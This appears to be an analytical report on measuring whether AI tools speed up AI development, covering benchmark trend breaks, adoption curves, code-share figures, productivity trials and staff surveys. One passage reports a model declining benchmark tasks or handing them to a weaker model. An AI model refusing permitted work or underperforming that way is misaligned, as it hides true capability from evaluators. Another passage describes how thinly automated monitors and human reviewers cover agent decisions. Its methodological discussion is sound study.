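Gaining eight points took between 9 and 16 months before the break, and between 5 and 7 months after it. The evidence for a break is decent but not overwhelming. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, a line with a break did better than a straight line about 80% of the time on the stricter of two tests. The analysis didn't compare the line with a break to a curve that accelerates gradually.

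The date of the break is imprecise, but its whole 90% range ends six months before February 2025, and Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code until then. For a model released in spring 2024, developers would also have done most of the research the year before. Engineers had autocomplete tools by then, but it is hard to see how those could have nearly doubled the rate of progress across the industry. So the largest acceleration in the public record almost certainly had a cause other than AI-assisted engineering.

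The usual explanation is reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that in the same few months developers also began using more computing power on each answer, so the record doesn't show how much each of the three contributed.

The timing seems to conflict with this explanation, because the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, five months after the estimated break and a few weeks after the end of the estimate's range. The method may explain part of this gap. It fits two lines that have to meet, which cannot represent a sudden jump, so the steeper line has to start early to reach the higher level on time.

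In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6 on the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. If extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that doesn't allow jumps could therefore put the break in the spring of 2024 even if nothing changed until that September. Alternatively, developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning in ordinary models before they released any reasoning models. Coding agents came too late to explain the break in either case.

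None of this shows what has driven progress since 2025. The fast trend might have slowed without AI tools. Reinforcement learning began from a small base, so developers could easily multiply the computing power they used for it at first, but that gets harder as the amounts grow. If AI tools offset that slowdown, the trend line would have stayed straight even though the tools mattered. If the line has bent a second time, we can't simply attribute the change to reasoning models again. The later bend would need its own explanation, and coding agents, which were available by then, could be part of it.

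### Saturation, tuning and other ways to misread a score

Finding a later bend depends on the scores of the newest models, which are the hardest to measure. The best models saturate some benchmarks, meaning they get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Near 100%, small differences in score have large effects on estimated capability. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the odds of success, as does going from 50% to 67%. A few errors in the answer key can then change a model's estimated capability more than a real improvement would. Newer, harder tests solve this, but for a while the top scores depend on only a few of them.

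Developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI cites evidence that models with downloadable weights do worse on private tests than closed models do, plausibly because their makers tune harder to public tests. A constant amount of tuning would raise every score without changing the trend, but if tuning increases from year to year, the index rises faster than real ability, which looks just like an acceleration. The best defence is to use tests that developers have never seen.

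The subject tested also matters, because overall and programming scores would give different dates for the same gain. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI score, 166, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found the reverse order on programming tests, where Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. The programming score is probably more relevant to whether AI speeds up its own development.

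Safety measures have recently made capability harder to measure. Claude Fable 5 declined some benchmark tasks or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. An evaluator can count such a task as a failure or accept the weaker model's answer, but neither choice measures what Fable 5 can do. If safeguards get stricter with each generation, measured progress will be slower than actual progress.

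High scores also don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Is there a second break?

Up to the summer of 2026, the public record contained no sign that capability gains were accelerating. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In mid-August the best public score was two points below the trend for reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra matched the trend in early September with a score of 166.

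Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave the model a score of 174. The September trend, extended to mid-November, predicted 168, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore six points, or five months, ahead of the trend, and at the top of the range Epoch AI would have expected if the trend had continued.

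One score at the edge of a range is weak evidence for a new trend, since about one new record in twenty should land above the range by chance. The edition also matters, because the same newsletter listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points more than in September. If Fable 5.2 gained as much from the revision, it would have scored about 171 on the September scale, well inside the range. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched eight days later, joined it at the top of the index, so this doesn't look like a fluke of one company's model.

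A real change of pace would take months or years to show. If the rate of progress doubled to 28 points a year, the best score would gain 14 points a year on the old trend line and be six points above it after about five months. If the rate rose by a fifth, which is Redwood Research's lower estimate of the effect of AI tools at Anthropic, reaching a six-point gap would take more than two years, and the range widens in the meantime.

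More scores would shorten the wait, but outsiders will get fewer of them because Anthropic has paused general releases. METR had more scores to work with at Anthropic, where it could estimate the recent speedup from AECI scores that included unreleased models.

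## Measuring adoption with diffusion curves, and why adoption is not output

If coding agents caused a recent acceleration in model releases, engineers must have adopted them before it began, so an analyst needs to date the spread of the tools as well as the releases. Analysts usually record the share of engineers using the tools at several dates and fit a diffusion curve, the S-shaped path that adoption of many new technologies follows. The curve gives a starting date, a speed and an eventual level of use. It doesn't measure how much users produce, and neither does the share of code that AI writes, though people often quote that share as a measure of output.

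### The S-curve

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing specially selected lines. In Iowa, the hybrid share of the corn acreage rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Southern states started later and moved more slowly. To compare them, Griliches fitted the same curve, the logistic, to data from 31 states:

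P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the adoption share at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The speed is b, while a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption reaches half the ceiling at t = −a/b. This is the midpoint, when the share is growing fastest. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

If the ceiling is 100%, the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, and it rises by b in every period. On this scale, going from 1% to 10% takes about as long as going from 50% to 92%. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains that at a speed of 1 a year, adoption takes four years to rise from 12% to 88%. Iowa's two figures imply a speed of almost exactly 1 a year.

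Griliches found each ceiling by trying different values until the transformed data lay close to a straight line. Many ceilings were well below 100%. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted hybrids almost exclusively, but in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas the share had settled at 30% to 60%, because hybrids weren't profitable on the poorer land there. Better hybrids could raise a ceiling. AI tools improve every few months, so both the ceiling and the speed of adoption may change while an analyst is collecting the data.

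Griliches used the curve only as a summary, "perhaps somewhat more sophisticated than a simple average". Years later, Griliches recalled doubting a formula in which adoption rises simply because time passes, and trying an alternative that tied the rate of adoption directly to profitability.

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, supplied a mechanism in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). In his model, the chance that someone who has not yet adopted a product does so in the next short period is proportional to

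p + qF

where F is the share of eventual adopters who already have it. The constant p represents outside influences such as advertising, and q represents imitation. If p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic with speed q. If q is zero, the S-shape disappears and adoption grows fastest at the start. An AI developer probably has some of both, since engineers copy their colleagues but management can also give everyone a new tool on the same day.

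### Gains can arrive long after the technology

A farmer who changed seed saw the result at the next harvest, but other technologies have taken much longer to have an effect. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes the best-known case, the electrification of American factories. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply over the next decade.

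Slow adoption was only part of the reason. Many factory owners at first replaced their central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory floor to suit the work.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why productivity can appear to fall at first when firms adopt a broadly useful technology. Firms spend heavily on training, new procedures and software. Official statistics include the cost of this work but omit much of what it creates, so measured productivity is too low while firms are investing and too high later, when the investment produces returns. After correcting for such investments related to computers and software, the economists estimated that American productivity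 at the end of 2017 was about 16% above the official level.

Something similar may be happening at AI developers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees there would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The time spent building these tools reduces output now but may increase it later.

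An analyst who sees no faster progress three months after engineers adopt a tool can't conclude that it doesn't help. But if the allowed lag has no limit, no result could ever show that the tool doesn't help, so the analyst should decide beforehand when the effect ought to appear. A software company can reorganise its code review much faster than a manufacturer can rebuild a factory. One or two release cycles seem a reasonable allowance, because the next models to launch were already in development when the tool arrived.

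### Claude's share of the code

The best-known adoption figure for an AI developer is Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic, which rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) cites a later figure for code contributions from a securities filing.

If the early share was 3% and the May share was 80%, the log-odds rose by 0.32 a month and Claude's share passed 50% around the start of 2026. Extending the same line gives 94% for September, which agrees with "over 90%". The share gained about five points a month up to May and perhaps half that afterwards. A logistic curve always flattens near the top, so the slowdown isn't a sign that engineers were losing interest.

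The figure also depends on what counts as "code". An Anthropic publication gives 80% for merged code, but The Decoder, a news site, gave more than 90% in its headline about the same publication. Tokenfeed, a news digest, attributes the gap to scripts and experimental work, which the higher number includes. If the September count also used a broader definition than the May count, part of the increase came from that change.

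The share of people who use a tool is different from the share of work done with it. Griliches noted that almost no farmer planted only hybrids on the first try, so the share of farmers using hybrids was higher than the share of land planted with them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily, and a figure that AI generated 50% of new code at Google. These are hard to compare because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of work.

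Hours of work avoid one of these problems because they have no upper limit. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. However, Dominguez (2026) notes in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that, according to the same study, an agent spends 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer. If the agent hours include that waiting, agents were active for closer to 1.2 hours per employee hour.

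### How Anthropic measures AI-led research

Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes a broader measure in which developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the paper appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and it gives the methods in enough detail for other companies to copy.

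The research measure uses a rating scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is the database that American economists use to break jobs down into tasks.

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of a task while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction |
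| 4, leads | Completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task with little or no human involvement |

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation level.

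By this measure, Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. It did none of the measured work autonomously. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at exactly level 3, one level below AI-led. A modest improvement in the tools or slightly more lenient grading could move much of that work into the AI-led category.

Epoch AI warned that its ratings were quite subjective. Anthropic's method adds the risk that a model misjudges the contribution of its own model family. Agents leave complete logs, but much of what researchers decide in conversation goes unrecorded, so a grader working from documents could underrate the human contribution. Anthropic could test for this by having researchers rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. It could also use the same version of the grader for both months, so that a change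 of grader isn't mistaken for a change in the work.

If Anthropic used July's task list to rate February, the early figure describes February's methods applied to July's mix of work. Task lists based on human work may also become outdated. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems might not need to do if they can share information in other ways. A company could automate that task or stop doing it, but only automating it would raise the measured share.

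The oversight figures suggest that people directly check very little of the agents' work. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so highest-priority ones go to a human reviewer. Anthropic also published a breakdown of computing power for one week in July. Outsiders could audit this measure most readily, because computing power is among the easiest research inputs to verify. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations monitor all three.

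### Fitting a curve to two points

Two figures are enough to fit a logistic curve if the analyst assumes a ceiling. If February is exactly 1%, August is 26% and the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds rose from ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 to ln(0.26/0.74) = −1.05. That is a rise of 3.55 in six months, or 0.59 a month. At that rate, AI-led work would reach 50% of the total, where the log-odds are zero, after another 1.05/0.59 = 1.8 months, in October 2026. It would go from 12% to 88% in under seven months, about seven times as fast as hybrid corn spread in Iowa.

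The forecast depends almost entirely on the assumptions. All the curves below pass through 26% in August, and all but one start at 1% in February.

| Curve | Reaches 50% | Share in mid-December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | October 2026 | 79% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100%, February at 0.1% | September 2026 | 95% |
| Logistic, ceiling 50% | Never | 47% |
| Straight line | February 2027 | 43% |
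| Bass model without imitation | April 2027 | 39% |

"Under 1%" is consistent with either of the first two rows. The choice of ceiling makes a bigger difference, and Griliches's way of finding it doesn't work here, because two points lie on a straight line whatever the ceiling is. Griliches also discarded observations below 5% of the ceiling, where small errors have large effects on the log-odds. That rule would remove February and leave one point, which isn't enough to determine a curve. Monthly figures from February to August would show whether the log-odds rose in a straight line, and figures from the autumn would start to distinguish the ceilings.

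None of these curves measures output. Claude could lead a quarter of the research while staff finished twice as much work as before, the same amount, or less because they spent so long correcting Claude's work. Griliches found that farmers switched faster where hybrids earned them more, so rapid adoption is weak evidence that users expect to benefit. But he had separate data on corn yields and could compare many districts. Anthropic is a single company, and its staff have other reasons to use Claude, including testing their own product.

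### When everyone has adopted

Hybrid corn also shows how much adoption and output can differ. Even where nearly every farmer planted hybrids, they yielded only about 15% to 20% more than the older varieties. Once adoption was complete, a better hybrid would have increased the harvest without changing the adoption share.

Claude's share of the code is now close to the same limit. Suppose engineers keep writing a fixed amount of code and Claude writes the rest.

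| Claude's share | Lines by Claude for each human line | Total code, compared with an 80% share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1× |
| 90% | 9 | 2× |
| 95% | 19 | 4× |
| 99% | 99 | 20× |

The first doubling of total code adds ten points to the share, and the next adds five. Going from 95% to 99% requires total code to grow fivefold, but would look like a minor change on a chart. The share can also rise while total code stays the same or falls, if engineers write less.

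A better model might not change the share of code that Claude writes. If Claude writes 95% of the code both before and after an upgrade, the upgrade may have made research twice as fast or had no effect. An analyst who correlates Claude's code share with capability gains would then find no relationship, but only because the share had almost stopped moving. The ratio of Claude's lines to human lines has no upper limit, but like the number of lines merged per engineer, it measures the amount of code and doesn't measure its quality.

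### What to measure besides adoption

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, drawn from experiments, staff surveys, operational records and company-level figures. Ten of them relate to how far AI has automated research. Each one could also change for other reasons, so the paper recommends using them together.

| Metric | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Potential for automation, before it happens | Real projects are longer and less clearly defined |
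| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Results depend on the tasks and the people's skill |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | Human ideas improve methods too |
| Staff surveys | Which tasks staff find AI useful for | Users are estimating their own gains |
| AI use in major decisions | Whether AI helps set the direction of research | The evidence comes from staff reports |
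| Researchers' time by activity | Which tasks AI has relieved and which now take longest | Less time on a task doesn't prove more output |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether a company needs fewer people | A growing company may hire anyway |
| Computing power by use | A shift towards running AI for internal work | Inefficient agents also use more |
| Capital's share of research spending | Computing power taking over from labour | Larger training runs raise it as well |
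| Actions AI may take without approval | How much independence a company allows AI | Staff may not use every permission |

Data on time allocation would fill the largest gap in the simple release-cycle calculation, which depends on how much of the original time was spent coding. Suppose researchers used to spend 40% of their week writing code and 10% reviewing it, and now spend 15% writing and 30% reviewing. Writing time has fallen by more than half, but the two activities together have only gone from 50% to 45% of the week. The time records would show that most of the time saved on writing had gone into review, despite a huge change in Claude's share of the code. The analyst would still need a measure of results to find out whether the company also completed more research.

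Capital's share of research spending, which Chan and colleagues define as computing costs divided by total research spending, is easier to calculate. If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, the share is 75%. When AI takes over work the company would otherwise have paid people to do, the share should rise. But if the company raises computing spending to $12 billion for a larger training run and staff spending to $3 billion, the share rises to 80% without any automation. Separating the computing power used to run internal AI agents from the power used for training would help distinguish automation from larger training runs.

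Headcount has a similar problem. Dominguez reports from the Anthropic employment study that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires. This could mean agents now do the work of junior engineers, but the figure covers only new hires, and the total number of researchers could still be growing.

Companies already hold most of the data for headcount, computing power and capital's share. Tracking researchers' time would require new software and raise privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders start by estimating headcount and computing use from public sources, and that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals.

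The computing power needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to measuring research output. If a developer needed half as much computing power this year as last year for the same result, its methods became twice as efficient. If efficiency began improving faster soon after researchers' coding time fell, and kept improving at the faster pace, that would be much better evidence that the tool is useful than a rise from 90% to 95% in the share of code written by Claude.

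## Estimating how much more engineers get done

Published estimates of how AI tools affect programmers' speed range from a 19% slowdown to a 13-fold time saving. The tools improved a great deal between the earliest and latest estimates, but much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as output and how they estimated what would have happened without AI.

There are four main ways to estimate how much more engineers get done with AI. A researcher can withhold AI at random, compare people who adopted a tool with similar people who hadn't, estimate how long finished work would have taken by hand, or ask staff what they think. Withholding AI at random isolates the tool's effect best in principle, but fewer and fewer programmers will agree to work without it.

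### Trials that withhold AI at random

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025 and has since repeated it with newer tools (METR, 2026). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they meant to do on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long the task took. Random assignment should have made hard tasks about as common with AI as without it.

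In METR's study of early-2025 AI tools, tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown figure is now out of date because the tools are, but the developers' mistaken belief still matters to anyone who relies on surveys. METR knows of no other study that has measured both perceived and actual gains for the same people.

Larger trials had found gains with earlier tools. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites one with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company, where productivity rose by 26% on average. Most of the gain came from junior developers. Senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing, and all sixteen developers in the slowdown trial were in that group. Staff at an AI company may be just as experienced, but they know the tools far better, so neither result applies directly to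 them.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

| Trial and group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84× |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22× |
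| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04× |

Both later intervals include zero, so these results don't establish that AI saved any time. METR also considers them unreliable because developers were avoiding working without AI. A growing share refused to join a study that required them to do half of their work without it. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

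A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI cuts the time for six of them by 10% and for the other four by 75%, which saves 14.4 of the 40 hours, or 36%. If the developer leaves those last four tasks out, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

Something similar may have affected the first trial. The post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more, because they were hard to describe as neat tasks.

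METR also cut the pay in the second trial from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that were meant to be done without it. If people abandon the slowest of those tasks, only the quicker ones count toward the average, and AI looks less useful than it is. Some participants also switched to unrelated work while an agent was running and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much more.

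METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same tasks. Assigning the tasks would stop people from choosing what to submit, but the tasks may not resemble the work people would choose themselves. Another option is to assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce selective task submission, but it would make recruitment harder and require more people to detect the same effect.

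An AI company could avoid most of the refusals by withholding only its newest model. It could give that model to a random half of its teams two weeks early while the other teams kept using the previous one. Comparing the two groups would measure the gain over the previous model, and the company could multiply such gains across several generations. However, two weeks is short for research, and teams with the new model might share its results with teams still waiting.

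### Records of what developers produce

Observational studies avoid the recruitment problem because the developers have already chosen their tools. The largest, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. The economists used Microsoft's internal records and public traces of AI use to identify when each developer started using an AI tool, then matched that developer with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Taking the comparison group from the past reduces the chance that its members were privately using AI too.

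The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended. The figures below combine the effects of adopting all three.

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
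| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3× |

The tools appear to have multiplied output by 17 if it is measured in lines of code, but raised it by only 30% if it is measured in releases. The economists attribute the difference to the work people still have to do in reviewing the code, combining it and deciding what to ship. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage and human effort at the next. At that value, extra code is of little use without extra human effort.

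To see how strict that limit is, suppose the two inputs have equal weight at some stage. Output is then

(0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of work arriving, H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. Agents loosen the limit when they also take over some of the later work, and the study finds signs that they do.

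Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the additional software. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, with little change on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share never reach even a modest audience. Either the additional applications aren't very good or users haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which.

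The main weakness is that developers choose when to adopt a tool. Someone who installs a coding agent because a big project is about to start would have written more code that month anyway. The economists checked for this by comparing activity before adoption and by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They found no sign that adopters' activity was already growing faster than that of their matches. The study mostly covers public projects and does not directly measure code quality. It also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which includes most of what an AI company writes to train its models.

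Counting output without subtracting the repair work would overstate the benefit of AI assistance, possibly by a lot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more than before, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

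Commits nearly tripled while METR's trials found time savings of 4% and 18%, but the two kinds of study measure different things. A trial compares how long a task the developer has already chosen takes with and without AI, while commits also include work people started because AI made it easy. The trials also missed some of the tasks where AI saves the most time.

### Estimating the effort behind OpenAI's code

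Epoch AI used a different method to study engineers at OpenAI, a frontier developer. It collected 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026 in the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each pull request without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. A daily total above 24 hours means more work than anyone could have done that day without AI.

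| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of manual work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI's headline finding is that the share rose from 2% to 8% in a year, but the 2% figure depends on two days out of 101. The share was 1% or less for the rest of 2025, then jumped in early 2026. That timing would fit a large improvement in the tools around the turn of the year.

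The trend is more trustworthy than the level. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so many days could be misclassified as above or below the 24-hour threshold. A constant error wouldn't create a rise. But if newer agents write longer code for the same feature, the models might estimate more hours for it even though it is no more useful. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

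### Reading the transcripts

Code records contain the finished work but not the hours people spent on it. Transcripts of sessions with a coding agent contain some information about both. METR analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated hours without AI / hours spent with AI

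One AI model summarised each session, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The average factor ranged from about 1.5 for one member of staff to about 13 for another.

METR checked the model against 34 human estimates. The model was usually within a factor of two or three and ranked tasks fairly well, but in most cases it estimated more hours than the people did. When several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the calculated one. The count of hours people worked may also be too low, since twenty minutes spent reading Claude's code without typing adds nothing to the total.

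The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may make people more productive in a way that trials with one task at a time don't measure. It may also encourage people to start less important work, because they give up nothing by using an idle agent.

Even an accurate factor would cover only the tasks for which people chose to use Claude. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a fourfold saving and four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours by hand, a gain of 2.5 times. But if the researcher also split an eight-hour day equally before AI arrived, that earlier day's work would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours, a gain of only 1.6 times. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the researcher now does four times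 as much coding.

### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap, and a company can run one on a model that nobody outside the company has used. Their weakness is that respondents have to imagine working without AI. The developers in the early-2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done similar tasks with and without it.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to improve the questions by asking separately about speed and value. Speed meant how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and value meant how much more useful their work had become. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while three differently worded questions about value had medians between 1.4 and 2 times. When a question used the same wording for each year, the median respondent estimated a value gain of 1.3 times for March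 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR has some reasons to think even the value answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also a problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, other respondents came from its staff's own networks, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

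Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive on average (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic, 2025). They estimated that the gain had been 20% a year earlier. Merged pull requests per engineer had risen by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, but there was no comparison group, so other changes at the company could have caused part of the rise.

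The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic included in the model's system card, comes from a March 2026 poll. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that 130 research staff took part. The self-reported gain at Anthropic rose from 1.5 times to about 4 times in seven months. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model than anything staff had in August, but the questions and respondents also differed.

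Developers in the early-2025 trial thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were actually working at 0.84 times, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, Anthropic's figure of 4 would fall to 2.7. There is no reason to expect the error to stay constant as tools and users change, and the correction doesn't account for extra work of low value.

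Other evidence from Anthropic suggests caution. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that this number would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as had happened with the previous model. During the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than they had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.

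### What a fourfold gain might mean

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis of the poll, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the number meant. The system card didn't give the question or indicate how long people had thought about their answers. Anthropic later published more details in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Greenblatt's larger point still applies to any such poll, because "productivity uplift" can refer to at least four quantities.

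| Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | The same as researcher uplift: how many times faster staff would have to work without AI |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times larger the company would have to be, with similar staff and no AI, to be equally productive |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Fraction of work done by AI | The share of the work that AI systems perform |

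Serial labor acceleration is worth much more than an equal parallel acceleration, because four times as many people have to coordinate and can't finish a sequence of dependent steps four times as fast. Current work acceleration can be very large if last week's work was mostly tasks that people only do with AI. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents were thinking of something like current work acceleration.

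Greenblatt doubts that the poll measured serial acceleration. His own estimate of 1.55 rises only to about 1.75 when limited to research engineering, and he believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic's own reasoning supports this doubt. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what staff reported. Under Redwood's formula, a 40-fold serial acceleration would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Either the two organisations have very different models of research, or Anthropic doesn't treat the poll's 4 as serial acceleration.

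Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the definitions and have thought about the question than from a random sample, and would ideally have an outside group interview them. METR would ask managers or people who study productivity at the company. A small, informed group should give more precise answers, but its members may have talked to one another and settled on a shared figure. METR (2026) had similar complaints about the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including its size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

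### Why cheap work inflates the estimates

When a task takes less time, people do more of it, and the additional work is usually worth less than the work they were already doing. Suppose a dashboard is worth two hours of an engineer's time but would take 20 hours to build without AI, so the engineer doesn't build it. If AI cuts the build time to one hour, the engineer gains one hour by building it. But a researcher who compares the build times with and without AI would record a saving of 19 hours.

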